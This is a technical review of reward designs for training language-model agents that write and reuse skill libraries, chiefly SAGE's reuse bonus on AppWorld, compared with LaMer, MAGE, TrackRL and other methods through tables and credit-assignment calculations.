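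After training with the reuse bonus, the agent solved 72.0% of tasks with the library and 71.4% without it. The library had a larger effect on efficiency, reducing the steps per task from 16.0 to 12.1. It also raised Scenario Goal Completion from 54.8% to 60.7%. The bonus thus strongly rewarded skill reuse, which barely affected how many tasks the agent finished but let it work in fewer steps and more consistently.

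Reusing skills can also do harm. In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared paired runs with and without access to skills on several benchmarks. Access improved the result in about 14% of pairs, made no clear difference in about 78% and worsened it in about 8%. They then trained agents on pairs of continuations with the same history, one using a skill and the other skipping it. The training favoured the continuation that succeeded, or the shorter one if both did. On ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, this reduced skill calls from 2.55 to 0.44 per task for an agent based on Qwen3-8B and raised its success rate by 10.9 points. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, the same method increased skill calls from 0.73 to 1.01 per task. The best amount of reuse evidently differs between environments. A bonus of 1 for every successful task with reuse would have pushed both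 agents towards using skills in as many tasks as possible.

### Credit for a skill that was used

The reuse bonus for task 1 gives the agent a much stronger reason to write skills than the chain bonus does. Let $p$ be the chance of finishing task 1 and $s$ the share of attempts that call the saved function in task 2. Writing the function adds $psu$ to the expected reward for task 1 under the reuse bonus and $ps(u-n)$ under the chain bonus. The table compares functions of different quality when $p = n = 0.6$ and the agent always calls the function ($s = 1$).

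| Function | Success rate in task 2 | Credit with chain bonus | Credit with reuse bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps | 0.7 | +0.06 | +0.42 |
| makes no difference | 0.6 | 0 | +0.36 |
| does harm | 0.4 | −0.12 | +0.24 |

Under the reuse bonus, the agent gets extra reward for writing any of these functions, including the harmful one. Better functions still get more reward, and the helpful function gets 0.06 more than the neutral one under both schemes. The rest of the credit is for writing a function that the agent later called.

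The larger credit also makes learning faster. By the rough calculation used for the chain bonus, a difference of 0.42 between attempts with and without a usable function would reach twice its standard error after about 50 attempts at task 1, while a difference of 0.06 would need about 3,400. If the agent calls the function only 30% of the time, these numbers rise to about 350 and 37,000. The reuse bonus can therefore teach the agent within a few updates that functions with general inputs earn more than hard-coded ones it can't reuse.

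It can also lead the agent to sacrifice too much in task 1. With $u$ at 0.7, writing a function that the agent always reuses raises the expected reward for task 1 even if it lowers the chance of finishing that task by almost 25 percentage points. The function raises the chance of finishing task 2 by only ten points.

Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, measured how often a model that succeeded with a skill would have succeeded without it. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra 240 logic and medical-calculation questions, once with a relevant written skill in the prompt and once without. The model was right both times on 204 questions, only with the skill on 23, only without it on 7, and never on 6. A bonus for success with a skill would have rewarded 227 answers, but the model also answered 204 of those questions (90%) correctly without the skill.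 Using the skills produced a net gain of 16 correct answers. In SAGE's terms, the success rate was $u = 0.946$ with the skill and $n = 0.879$ without it, so the incentive to use the skill would have been 0.07 from the outcome reward and 1.01 from the reuse bonus.

Guo and colleagues also built two rules for deciding when to load a skill for a new question. One rule used only the record of successes with the skill and loaded it in 99.4% of cases. The other used the paired results and loaded it in 26.3%. Both reached a 91.3% success rate. The rules operated outside the model, whose parameters stayed fixed, and the skills were text, which makes the prompt longer. A saved function usually replaces several steps, so an unnecessary call may add no work or even save some. But SAGE's reuse bonus relies on the same information as the rule that loaded the skill in almost every case.

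Wang and colleagues report a measure with the same limitation, the success rate among tasks in which the agent used a skill. This rate more than doubled between the untrained model and the fully trained one, but the agent's success rate with an empty library also doubled. The agent may therefore have done better with skills largely because it had become better at AppWorld in general.

### What counts as using a skill

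The reward depends on $S$, but the formula does not specify how a program should decide whether the agent used a skill. According to *Amazon Science SAGE*, a review of the public code last checked in June 2026, the training program stores the functions defined in task 1, puts them into the prompt for task 2, and counts later calls to those functions by name. It adds the bonus if the task succeeds. The review found no test in the code that compares results with and without a skill, and it warns that a call may be incidental or redundant.

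So one call to a login function can earn the full bonus. In the recorded chain described earlier, the agent called all five of its saved functions, but calling only `phone_login` would have earned the same reward. A check that looks only at names would also treat a function as reused if the agent rewrote it from scratch in task 2 under its old name. The check does reliably exclude chains in which the agent never mentions a saved function from the bonus, whereas the chain bonus rewards those chains as much as any other.

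Counting reuse directly guards against a mistake researchers made with earlier skill libraries, which was to rely mainly on accuracy as evidence of reuse. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined TroVE and LEGO-Prover, two systems that save tools for mathematics, and found that neither directly reused the tools it had learned. The accuracy gains reported in the original papers had other causes. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) looked more closely at LEGO-Prover, which writes lemmas while proving theorems. It counted a lemma as reused only if it appeared in at least two proofs, and checked separately for lemmas copied word for word and those reused by name. It found no evidence of direct reuse, and little sign of reuse even when partial matches were counted.

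Written skills need a different check, because the agent doesn't execute them. *SkillForge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows the agent a list of skill titles with one-line summaries. To read a skill in full, the agent has to write a tag containing its name, and the program logs the request. The log records that the agent asked for the advice, but not whether it followed it. *SkillForge* rewards only the task's outcome, so a request is rewarded or penalized along with the rest of the rollout. On AppWorld, removing explicit requests lowered Task Goal Completion from 44.6% to 33.3% for an agent based on Qwen3-4B, about the same as removing the skills altogether (34.5%). Making skill use visible can therefore help even without a bonus for it.

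The number of attempted skill calls can also be much higher than the number that work. Before training, only 44.0% of the skill calls that Chen and colleagues recorded on BFCL were valid and ran to completion. SAGE's requirement that the task succeed filters out many broken calls, but an agent can call a function, get an error and finish the task another way, and the failed call will still match the name.

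### Longer chains

Wang and colleagues also give a general formula for chains of $K$ tasks. Let $S_{k,i}$ be 1 if task $i$ uses a skill written in task $k$, and let $U_k$ be 1 if task $k$ uses a skill from any earlier task. The reward for task $k$ is

$$R^k = r^k + \mathbf{1}[r^k = 1]\max_{k<i\le K}\big(\mathbf{1}[r^i = 1]\,S_{k,i}\big) + \mathbf{1}[r^k = 1]\,U_k$$

The first added term rewards writing a skill, and the second rewards using one. The first task can't earn the bonus for use because it has no earlier skills to use, and the last task can't earn the bonus for writing because no task follows it. A task in the middle can earn both and reach a reward of 3.

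Each product inside the maximum is 1 if that later task succeeded with a skill from task $k$ and 0 if it didn't, so the maximum is 1 if this happens at least once. If the formula added the products instead, a function from task 1 that the agent used successfully in nine later tasks would earn task 1 a bonus of 9, far more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task. The cap applies only to the bonus for writing a skill. Each of the nine later tasks still earns its own bonus for using the function, so a single function can earn ten bonuses across a chain of ten tasks.

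A drawback of the cap is that a function that works in one later task earns as much as one that works in all of them. The cap also reduces the differences in reward that GRPO compares between attempts, because more attempts earn the writing bonus as the chain gets longer. If each later task has a 70% chance of succeeding with a skill from task 1, then 70% of the successful attempts at task 1 earn the bonus in a chain of two. In a chain of three, 91% earn it if the later results are independent.

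Wang and colleagues trained one agent on chains of three tasks, with 576 attempts per update instead of 384 and otherwise similar settings.

| Tasks per chain in training | TGC | SGC | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.0 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 1.5 | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| 3 | 70.6 ± 3.6 | 54.8 ± 4.2 | 14.3 | 2,585 |

The difference in Task Goal Completion is within the variation between test runs. The difference in Scenario Goal Completion is larger, but amounts to about three of the 56 test scenarios. The ranges come from testing the same trained model three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The 75% increase in tokens is the clearest difference. It is still surprising that the longer chains didn't help, because the test runs all three tasks of a scenario in order, and the agent trained on pairs had never trained with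 a library from two earlier tasks.

The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that rewards become uneven across positions. The tasks in a scenario are so similar that the agent writes most of its useful functions during the first, so that task earns mainly bonuses for writing functions and the later tasks earn mainly bonuses for using them. This can't be the whole explanation, because a chain of two is divided even more sharply, and Wang and colleagues count that division as an advantage of the shorter chain. A higher average reward at one position also doesn't distort training by itself, since SAGE subtracts a separate baseline at each position. But chain length does change the balance of the training data. The first task, where the agent writes most of its skills, accounts for half of the attempts in a chain of two and only a third in a chain of three. The possible reward of 3 in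 the middle task may also encourage the agent to write new functions when the old ones would do, which would fit the longer output.

The other explanation is the drift between libraries mentioned earlier, which would be greatest at task 3. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, derived how much noise such comparisons add. They studied search agents and grouped rollouts by features such as the number of searches. With a single baseline for all rollouts, the advantage of rollout $i$ in subgroup $k$ splits into two parts:

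$$R_i - \bar{R} = (R_i - \bar{R}_k) + (\bar{R}_k - \bar{R})$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of all rollouts and $\bar{R}_k$ is the average of the subgroup. The second part is the same for every rollout in the subgroup, whatever the agent did. Across all rollouts, it adds variance equal to the variance of the subgroup averages around $\bar{R}$.

In the earlier example of unequal libraries, with success rates of 80% and 20%, the variance of the outcome reward is 0.25, of which 0.09, or 36%, comes from the difference between libraries. If the success rates diverge to 90% and 10% by task 3, the share rises to 64%. If every attempt calls a saved function, the reuse bonus doubles the reward of every success, so these shares don't change.

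*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem within single tasks. In ALFWorld and the simulated shopping site WebShop, the researchers compared ordinary advantages with those calculated only from steps that shared the same current state and history. The two differed noticeably, and they differed more when the baseline came from whole rollouts, as in GRPO. Giving more weight to comparisons between steps with matching histories improved the agents' results.

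These findings make the explanation plausible, but they don't show that libraries diverge in SAGE. The agent can repair faulty functions during task 2, which could make the libraries more alike by task 3. The larger batch also averages out some of the noise. SAGE couldn't easily apply the remedy Zhu and colleagues propose, comparing rollouts only within their subgroup, because each of its eight attempts has its own library. It would first have to run several attempts at task 3 from the same library.

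## What happened when the rewards were compared

In SAGE's tests, the fine-tuned agent did about equally well with and without its skill library, so rewarding reuse should affect how often the agent reuses functions more than how many tasks it finishes. Wang and colleagues trained a separate agent with each of the three rewards and tested them on Test-Normal, which has 168 tasks in 56 scenarios.

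| Reward in training | TGC | SGC | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse bonus | 72.0 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 1.5 | 12.1 ± 0.2 | 1,475 ± 127 |
| Outcome reward | 69.8 ± 1.0 | 55.4 ± 1.4 | 13.1 ± 0.2 | 1,469 ± 61 |
| Chain bonus | 67.9 ± 2.1 | 56.6 ± 1.6 | 15.7 ± 0.3 | 1,361 ± 58 |

The agent trained with the reuse bonus finished the most tasks and scenarios, and took the fewest steps. The chain bonus produced the lowest Task Goal Completion but a slightly higher Scenario Goal Completion than the outcome reward. The differences, about three fewer tasks and less than one additional scenario, are too small to confirm the prediction that a reward favouring joint success would have this effect.

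The differences in steps are much clearer. The chain bonus agent needed 30% more steps than the reuse bonus agent, although it wrote fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute both results to skills, since calling a saved function replaces several steps, while writing a general function with its documentation uses tokens. The reuse bonus agent wrote about 122 tokens per step and the chain bonus agent about 87.

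### How often the agents used their skills

Wang and colleagues also measured skill use on the test tasks. They counted how many functions each agent saved and how many of those it later used, and calculated the share of tasks with a library in which it used at least one saved function. The reuse bonus agent ranked first on all three measures by a wide margin. The chain bonus agent used skills less than the outcome agent, which had never received a bonus. When an agent used a skill, it finished the task about equally often under all three rewards.

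Wang and colleagues conclude that the reuse bonus made agents use skills more often, and that agents learn to apply skills successfully whichever reward they train on. But the equal success rates are hard to interpret. An agent that seldom reuses a function may save it for obvious cases such as logging in, while an agent that reuses functions everywhere will also try them where they may not fit. If the second agent succeeds as often as the first, it may be the better user of skills. Alternatively, the success rate may mainly reflect general ability, which differed by only about four points of TGC among the three agents.

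### Did the chain bonus reinforce working without skills?

The low skill reuse under the chain bonus is the most surprising result. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the agent first getting used to completing chains without skills, a habit the bonus then reinforced. The first half fits their data, because the fine-tuned model used skills no more often than the untrained one.

The group average creates a problem for the second half. Suppose there are eight attempts at task 2, six without reuse and two with it, and half of each kind finish both tasks while the rest finish neither. Each success earns 2 and each failure 0, so the average is 1 and the advantages are +1 and −1. The three successes without reuse push the agent away from skills, but the three failures without reuse push it back by the same amount. The one success and one failure with reuse also cancel.

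The explanation therefore holds only if reuse did worse at first. The untrained model finished fewer tasks with a library than without one, but the fine-tuned model did about equally well either way. Reuse probably did no worse on the training tasks, since the fine-tuning examples were Claude's successful chains from those same tasks.

The test averages are too noisy to rule out a small loss from reuse. Suppose that reuse lowered the success rate in task 2 by five percentage points, and that the agent finished task 1 60% of the time. Reuse would then lower the expected reward by 0.08 under the chain bonus and by 0.05 under the outcome reward. Both rewards would discourage reusing skills, so the agent trained on the outcome reward should also have stopped reusing them, only more slowly.

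A loss confined to easy scenarios would separate the two rewards better. An agent that usually succeeds without a saved function has little to gain from using one, and a faulty function can make it fail. Suppose reuse lowers the success rate by five points in easy scenarios, where the agent finishes task 1 90% of the time, and raises it by five points in equally many hard ones, where the agent finishes task 1 10% of the time. The outcome reward then has no average pull, while the chain bonus has an average pull of −0.02 because it counts the easy scenarios more heavily. This would be consistent with the equal scores after fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues do not break down skill use by difficulty.

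Chance could explain the lower reuse without such assumptions. The chain bonus makes the reward noisier, and SAGE does not divide that noise out of its updates. A habit that doesn't affect success will therefore drift randomly, and further under the chain bonus than under the outcome reward. In a single training run, that drift could easily have been towards less reuse. Several runs with each reward would show whether the direction repeats.

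A more direct test would measure the effect of skills during training. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes TrackRL, a system that does this with written skills. Within each group of attempts at one task, TrackRL randomly selects which attempts see a given skill. It estimates the skill's effect under the current policy as the difference in success rate between attempts with and without it, and updates the estimate as training proceeds. If SAGE had also randomly withheld saved functions within each group, it would be possible to tell whether having them lowered success early on.

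### What reuse adds and what training adds

Wang and colleagues' tests with an empty library help separate the two effects. The agent still wrote functions during a task but couldn't carry them to the next.

| Agent | Library | TGC | SGC | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | in use | 30.7 ± 3.1 | 19.6 ± 1.4 | 13.4 |
| Untrained | empty | 34.7 ± 3.0 | 14.9 ± 3.1 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned | in use | 55.2 ± 1.5 | 41.7 ± 1.7 | 11.4 |
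| Fine-tuned | empty | 54.8 ± 2.1 | 39.9 ± 2.2 | 13.5 |
| Trained with reuse bonus | in use | 72.0 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 1.5 | 12.1 |
| Trained with reuse bonus | empty | 71.4 ± 0.5 | 54.8 ± 0.8 | 16.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement in TGC came from the change in the model. Reinforcement learning raised TGC by 16.6 points with an empty library, and access to saved functions added another 0.6. Reuse contributed more to SGC, which rose from 39.9% to 60.7%. Reinforcement learning with an empty library accounted for 14.9 points of that rise, and access to saved functions added 5.9, a little over a quarter of the total.

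Those 5.9 points do not prove that the agent had learned to reuse skills well, because the library also raised the untrained agent's SGC by 4.7 points, even though it made that agent fail more tasks. Shared functions may explain both results, because they make the tasks in a scenario succeed or fail together. After fine-tuning, the library added only 1.8 points to SGC. Each of the three gains amounts to between one and a little over three scenarios, and they do not rise steadily with training.

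The best-supported effect of reuse is that it saves steps. The trained agent took 3.9 fewer steps per task with its library than without it. The library is empty for the first task of each scenario in both conditions, so if that task takes equally long in both, the agent saved an average of almost six steps on each of the other two. The chain bonus agent averaged 15.7 steps with its library, close to the reuse bonus agent's 16.0 without one, which fits the finding that the chain bonus agent seldom called its functions.

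In the empty-library test, the agent trained with the reuse bonus had a TGC of 71.4%, still above the 69.8% that the outcome agent reached with a library. Reuse during the test therefore can't explain most of the gap in finished tasks. The bonus may have improved the agent's general skill at AppWorld, perhaps by giving a training signal in groups where every attempt succeeded, or this training run may have gone better by chance. The agent's advantage in SGC disappeared without the library, with a score of 54.8% against 55.4% for the outcome agent with one. Wang and colleagues report this test only for the agent trained with the reuse bonus, so it is unclear how much the other two agents gained from their libraries.

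### How large the differences are

The gap of 5.3 points in SGC between the reuse bonus and the outcome reward corresponds to about three of the 56 scenarios. If the reuse bonus agent solved every scenario the outcome agent solved and three more, a split that one-sided would occur by chance a quarter of the time, as often as three fair coin flips all land the same way. The evidence is weaker if each agent solved some scenarios that the other missed. With a split of eight to five, for example, coin flips would give a result at least as uneven 58% of the time.

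The ranges in the tables do not settle the comparison, because they cover only repeated tests of one trained model. They leave out variation between training runs, where a different random seed would produce different rollouts and a different model. The way Wang and colleagues selected a model adds more chance variation. They saved SAGE's model every five updates and kept the one with the best combined TGC and SGC on a development set of 60 tasks. That set has only 20 scenarios, so a single scenario changes its SGC by five points.

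Two of the baselines show roughly how much such choices matter. LOOP, an earlier training method for AppWorld, scored 71.3% in TGC and 53.6% in SGC without a skill library. Wang and colleagues' own version, which they call baseline GRPO, scored 69.2% and 51.8%. The two methods use nearly the same algorithm and start from the same Qwen model. The main differences are that LOOP reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates and trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Their TGC scores differ by 2.1 points, about the same as the gap between the reuse bonus and the outcome reward.

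All the SAGE results so far also depend on an ideal library, which shows the agent only functions from the current scenario. This is possible in testing because AppWorld labels its scenarios, but a deployed agent would have to search for relevant skills. When Wang and colleagues matched tasks by the overlap in their wording, the agent trained with the reuse bonus kept a TGC of 72.0% and an SGC of 60.1%. This search works unusually well on AppWorld because tasks from the same scenario have almost the same wording. The scores fell to 66.3% and 56.0% when an embedding model, which represents texts as vectors to compare their meaning, matched the task directly to stored functions. The search method affected SGC almost as much as the choice of reward did.

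### Baselines and the starting model

In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, SAGE scored 8.9 points higher on SGC than baseline GRPO, with 26% fewer steps and 59% fewer tokens. But the two agents differed in more than the reward. SAGE's agent first learned from Claude's examples, trained on chains of tasks and had a library during the test. A second baseline removed the first of these differences by applying GRPO, without a library, to the same fine-tuned model.

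| Training | Starting model | TGC | SGC | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no library | untrained | 69.2 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| GRPO, no library | fine-tuned | 66.1 | 51.2 | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE, outcome reward | fine-tuned | 69.8 | 55.4 | 13.1 | 1,469 |
| SAGE, reuse bonus | fine-tuned | 72.0 | 60.7 | 12.1 | 1,475 |

The saving in tokens evidently comes from the fine-tuning, since GRPO from the fine-tuned model used fewer tokens than SAGE. Most of the saving in steps also disappears in this comparison, because SAGE's 12.1 steps is only 5% below GRPO's 12.8. In the empty-library test, the reuse bonus agent needed 16.0 steps without its functions, far more than an agent trained to work without any. The library therefore saved many steps for an agent trained with one, but few compared with an agent that never had one.

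SAGE with the outcome reward scored 3.7 points higher on TGC and 4.2 higher on SGC than GRPO trained from the same starting model. Replacing the outcome reward with the reuse bonus added another 2.2 and 5.3 points, respectively. The comparison between the two rewards is cleaner because it is meant to isolate the reward, whereas the gain over GRPO combines the effects of several changes, including the task chains, the library during testing and a larger batch of 384 attempts per update instead of 288.

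The starting model mattered far more than the reward. SAGE reached a TGC of only 40.7% with the reuse bonus but no fine-tuning, although GRPO without a library had raised the same untrained model to 69.2%. A model that cannot yet write working functions seldom uses one to finish the second task, so it seldom earns the bonus. Wang and colleagues tried two ways to prepare the model without Claude's help. In self-distillation, the model learned from examples it had produced itself, and SAGE then reached 66.5% in TGC and 53.6% in SGC. In RL warm-up, the model first trained with GRPO in the skill-writing format but without a library, and SAGE then reached 68.3% in TGC and 55.3% in SGC.

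The reuse bonus therefore led to more finished tasks than plain GRPO only when the agent had first learned from Claude. Claude's examples raised SAGE's SGC by 5.4 points over the warm-up, almost exactly the gain that came from adding the reuse bonus to the outcome reward. With the same examples, the TGC of GRPO without a library fell from 69.2% to 66.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning kept that agent too close to the patterns it had copied.

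The evidence for SAGE as a whole is stronger than the evidence for its reward. On Test-Challenge, the set of 417 tasks with unfamiliar apps, SAGE finished 50.1%, compared with 45.7% for LOOP and 40.7% for baseline GRPO. SAGE finished about 39 more tasks than baseline GRPO. Wang and colleagues compared the three rewards only on Test-Normal. Repeating that comparison on Test-Challenge would provide two and a half times as many scenarios.

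### Extra rewards in other skill systems

Later experiments with other agents give mixed results. In *Skill-V*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld and the shopping site WebShop, using a library of written skills. Each skill can have a rubric, a list of checks such as required steps and forbidden actions that a program applies to the record of an attempt. The rubrics are normally used only to find skills that need revision, but in one test on ALFWorld they also supplied a process reward, given for what the agent does along the way. The success rate was 93.8% with this reward and 95.3% without it, so the researchers kept only the task reward.

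That result is weak evidence that process rewards do harm. The validation batch had 64 attempts, so the two percentages correspond to 60 and 61 successes, and the gap may be a single attempt. The extra reward also had little left to improve. In the final version, the rubrics' overall verdict differed from the task's outcome in only about 3% of cases, so a reward based on them would mostly have repeated the outcome reward.

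Skill-V also differs from SAGE in that its process reward is for behaviour that satisfies the rubrics, whether or not the agent used a skill, and its training has no task chains. The agent doesn't write the skills, so no reward can teach it to write better ones. An external language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposes new skills after failures and revises the rubrics. The library contributes more to success than it does in SAGE. With the final policy held fixed, success rose from 78.6% without skills to 95.3% with the full library. A plausible reason is that the external model can supply advice the agent would not have worked out, whereas SAGE's functions contain only what the agent did in an earlier task.

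*Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) had more success with extra rewards. Its agent answers expert-level exam questions. When it lacks some knowledge, it can search the web, turn what it finds into a skill and save that skill for later questions. One part of the reward is a reuse score. To compute it, a frozen copy of the base model attempts three similar questions with the new skill and again without it. The score is 0.5 if the skill makes no difference, rises towards 1 if it helps and falls towards 0 if it does harm. Unlike SAGE's bonus, this score depends on the improvement over working without the skill.

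An agent based on Qwen3-8B and trained with the full reward averaged 60.7% accuracy on questions in mathematics, history and law. Accuracy fell to 57.6% without the terms for skill quality and to 56.7% with the task reward alone. The three subjects contain 1,253 questions, so the 3.1-point drop from removing the skill-quality terms is about 39 answers and is less likely than SAGE's gap to come from the choice of test questions. As in SAGE, the reported spread covers repeated evaluation runs but not repeated training.

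The 3.1-point drop reflects the loss of two scores, because Ye and colleagues removed the reuse score together with a grounding score, in which another model judges whether the retrieved pages support the skill. The parts of the reward also interact. Removing only the part that governs when to search lowered performance by 3.8 points, almost as much as removing every extra reward, and the agent then searched on 96.6% of questions instead of 65.9%. The losses from removing each part separately add up to 8.7 points, more than twice the loss from removing them all. Dropping one part of a combined reward therefore also changes what the remaining parts encourage.

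*Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some further support to rewards for usefulness. The researchers trained a model to edit skills and rewarded each edit based on later improvement. When they used the verifier's direct score as the reward instead, the model performed about as well as one with only supervised training. Shi and colleagues likewise found that success on ALFWorld fell from 97.5% to 90.2% without their two additional objectives for selecting and writing skills. In both studies, the model being trained was responsible for the skills, as in SAGE but not in Skill-V.

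None of these experiments repeats SAGE's comparison, in which the bonus depends on whether a later task used an earlier skill. TrackRL comes closest in subject, since Zhu, Duan and colleagues also tested it on AppWorld. They gave no bonus for attempts made with skills because they were concerned that it might teach the agent to rely on skills instead of finishing tasks. TrackRL outperformed two systems that do give such bonuses, both with and without skills available. An agent can therefore do well without a reuse bonus, but TrackRL also chooses, tests and retires skills differently from those systems, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding a bonus would have helped or hurt.

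## Passing credit from later tasks to earlier ones

SAGE gives the same reuse bonus for a saved function that made task 2 possible as for one that made no difference. Several newer methods replace this fixed bonus with a reward based on measurements. LaMer and MAGE add the results of later attempts to the reward for earlier ones. Skill1, Skill-alpha, Skill-R1 and ReSkill try to estimate how much a skill adds to what the agent could already do.

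### Adding later results to earlier attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to learn from several attempts at the same task. Its method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts from the same initial state and stops at the first success. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The prompt for the next attempt contains the earlier attempts and reflections. The model's parameters stay fixed across these attempts, so any improvement has to come from the text in the prompt.

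In ordinary training, a failed attempt earns nothing, even if it revealed where all the obstacles were. LaMer gives it a share of what follows. For an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$, the return (the total reward credited to that action) is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward earned from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total reward of a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts. The formula applies the discount $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, once for each attempt that separates the action from the reward. The table shows the returns of the three attempts when success earns a reward of 1. It omits a further discount within each attempt.

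| First success | Returns with $\gamma = 0.6$ | Returns with $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| attempt 1 | 1 | 1 |
| attempt 2 | 0.6, 1 | 0.9, 1 |
| attempt 3 | 0.36, 0.6, 1 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |
| never | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

An early success still earns the most, but with a high discount factor $\gamma$, a later success earns only slightly less. Suppose the agent has up to three attempts at a task. It can try to solve the task directly, with a 30% chance of success on each attempt, or use the first attempt to explore, which lowers that attempt's chance to 10% but raises the chance on each of the next two to 60%. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the first attempt's average return is 0.48 for the direct approach and 0.50 for exploring. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 0.61 and 0.76. When $\gamma$ is below about 0.54, the direct approach has the higher return, even though it solves the task within three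 attempts only 66% of the time, compared with 86% for exploring.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, on MineSweeper and on WebShop. Their strongest baseline was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares steps taken from the same state. The table lists the percentage of tasks solved.

| Environment | GiGPO, one attempt | LaMer, one attempt | GiGPO, up to three | LaMer, up to three |
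|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer's agent did worse on the first attempt than an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but much better by the third, as expected if it had learned to explore. Ordinary training would be better in those two environments when the agent gets only one try. In ALFWorld, after training on four types of household task, LaMer's agent solved 81.0% and 50.2% of tasks in two types it had never seen, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

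These gains come from the whole procedure, including the reflections, so changing only the discount is a cleaner test of passing reward back to earlier attempts. Jiang and colleagues found that a discount of 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and WebShop, and 0.9 on MineSweeper, where early clicks reveal information that later attempts need. Both methods used 24 attempts per task in each update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts have to run one after another.

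LaMer's reflections are the part of the method most like skill writing. The agent writes a reflection after one attempt, and the reward from the next attempt is used to train how it writes that reflection. Passing on only the reflections also worked best on MineSweeper, where the agent solved 80.5% of boards, compared with 69.5% when it saw only the records of earlier attempts and 74.4% when it saw both.

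Under the same formula, the reward for task 1 in SAGE's chains of two tasks would be $r^1 + \gamma r^2$. In the earlier group of four attempts, with $\gamma = 0.6$, the advantages for task 1 would be +0.8 for A (both tasks finished), +0.2 for B (only task 1), −0.2 for C (only task 2) and −0.8 for D (neither). The chain bonus gave both C and D an advantage of −0.75.

A skill that raises the success rate in task 2 by $g$ would add $\gamma g$ to the expected reward for task 1. With $g = 0.1$ this is 0.06, the same as under the chain bonus when the agent finishes task 1 60% of the time. But the reward would be less noisy, so by the rough calculation used earlier, the difference would reach twice its standard error after about 1,450 attempts at task 1, compared with 3,400 under the chain bonus. As with the chain bonus, most of the reward would be unrelated to the skill.

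LaMer's results don't show that this would work, because LaMer repeats the same task, while SAGE moves on to a different one. When a task restarts from the same state, the most valuable thing to remember is often a fact about that case, such as the position of a mine. A login function with the current user's address written into it would work on a second attempt at the same task but fail for the next user. Rewards from repeated attempts therefore give the agent no particular reason to make a skill general.

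### Paying for improvement on the last attempt

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, kept LaMer's series of attempts but changed the reward. If $R_n$ is the score of attempt $n$, the attempt earns

$$D_n = R_n - R_{n-1}, \qquad R_0 = 0$$

Added up over three attempts, everything cancels except the last score:

$$(R_1 - 0) + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

A series that fails twice and then succeeds earns 0, 0 and +1. A series that succeeds, fails and succeeds again earns +1, −1 and +1. Both total 1, while an agent that succeeds twice and then fails ends with 0. Earlier gains and losses cancel, so the undiscounted total depends only on the last attempt. Potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing which behaviour earns most, relies on the same kind of cancellation. An agent trained on the undiscounted total can treat every attempt but the last as practice. It can fail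 while gathering information without lowering its total, and an early success that it can't repeat adds nothing.

That is how Yang and colleagues describe their objective, but they trained with a discount of 0.6, and discounted improvements don't cancel. If each improvement counts once, the return for the first attempt is

$$R_1 + 0.6(R_2 - R_1) + 0.36(R_3 - R_2) = 0.4R_1 + 0.24R_2 + 0.36R_3$$

The published formula gives weights of 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72 instead, because it adds the full returns of later attempts, which already include the improvements after them. On either reading, the first attempt's score has a weight of 0.4, so training gave the agent some reason to succeed early rather than treat its first attempt purely as practice.

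In a comparison of rewards within the same training setup, rewarding improvement between attempts worked best. With this reward, MAGE's agent solved 66.4% of WebShop tasks on the first attempt and had solved all of them by the fifth. With a reward in the style of LaMer, the WebShop success rate rose by only about 0.8 points over the series of attempts. The gap on ALFWorld was small, at 91.4% against 89.8%. The percentages suggest a test of 128 tasks, in which case the gap is two tasks. Rewarding each attempt only for its own result gave lower final scores than rewarding improvement.

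The WebShop result is hard to reconcile with LaMer's original one, where success rose by 21 points between the first attempt and the third. Yang and colleagues used the same base model as Jiang and colleagues but let it reason before acting, an option that Jiang and colleagues had switched off. They also carried only reflections from one attempt to the next, a change that had improved LaMer in the original experiments. The failure of LaMer's reward in this comparison may therefore depend on a detail of the setup or on a single training run.

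MAGE also played games against a range of fixed opponents, and the results give some evidence on the problem of unequal starting points. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the agent reached 67.2% when the training program compared only attempts against the same type of opponent, and 54.7% when the comparison groups mixed opponents. SAGE has a similar problem because its attempts at task 2 start from different libraries.

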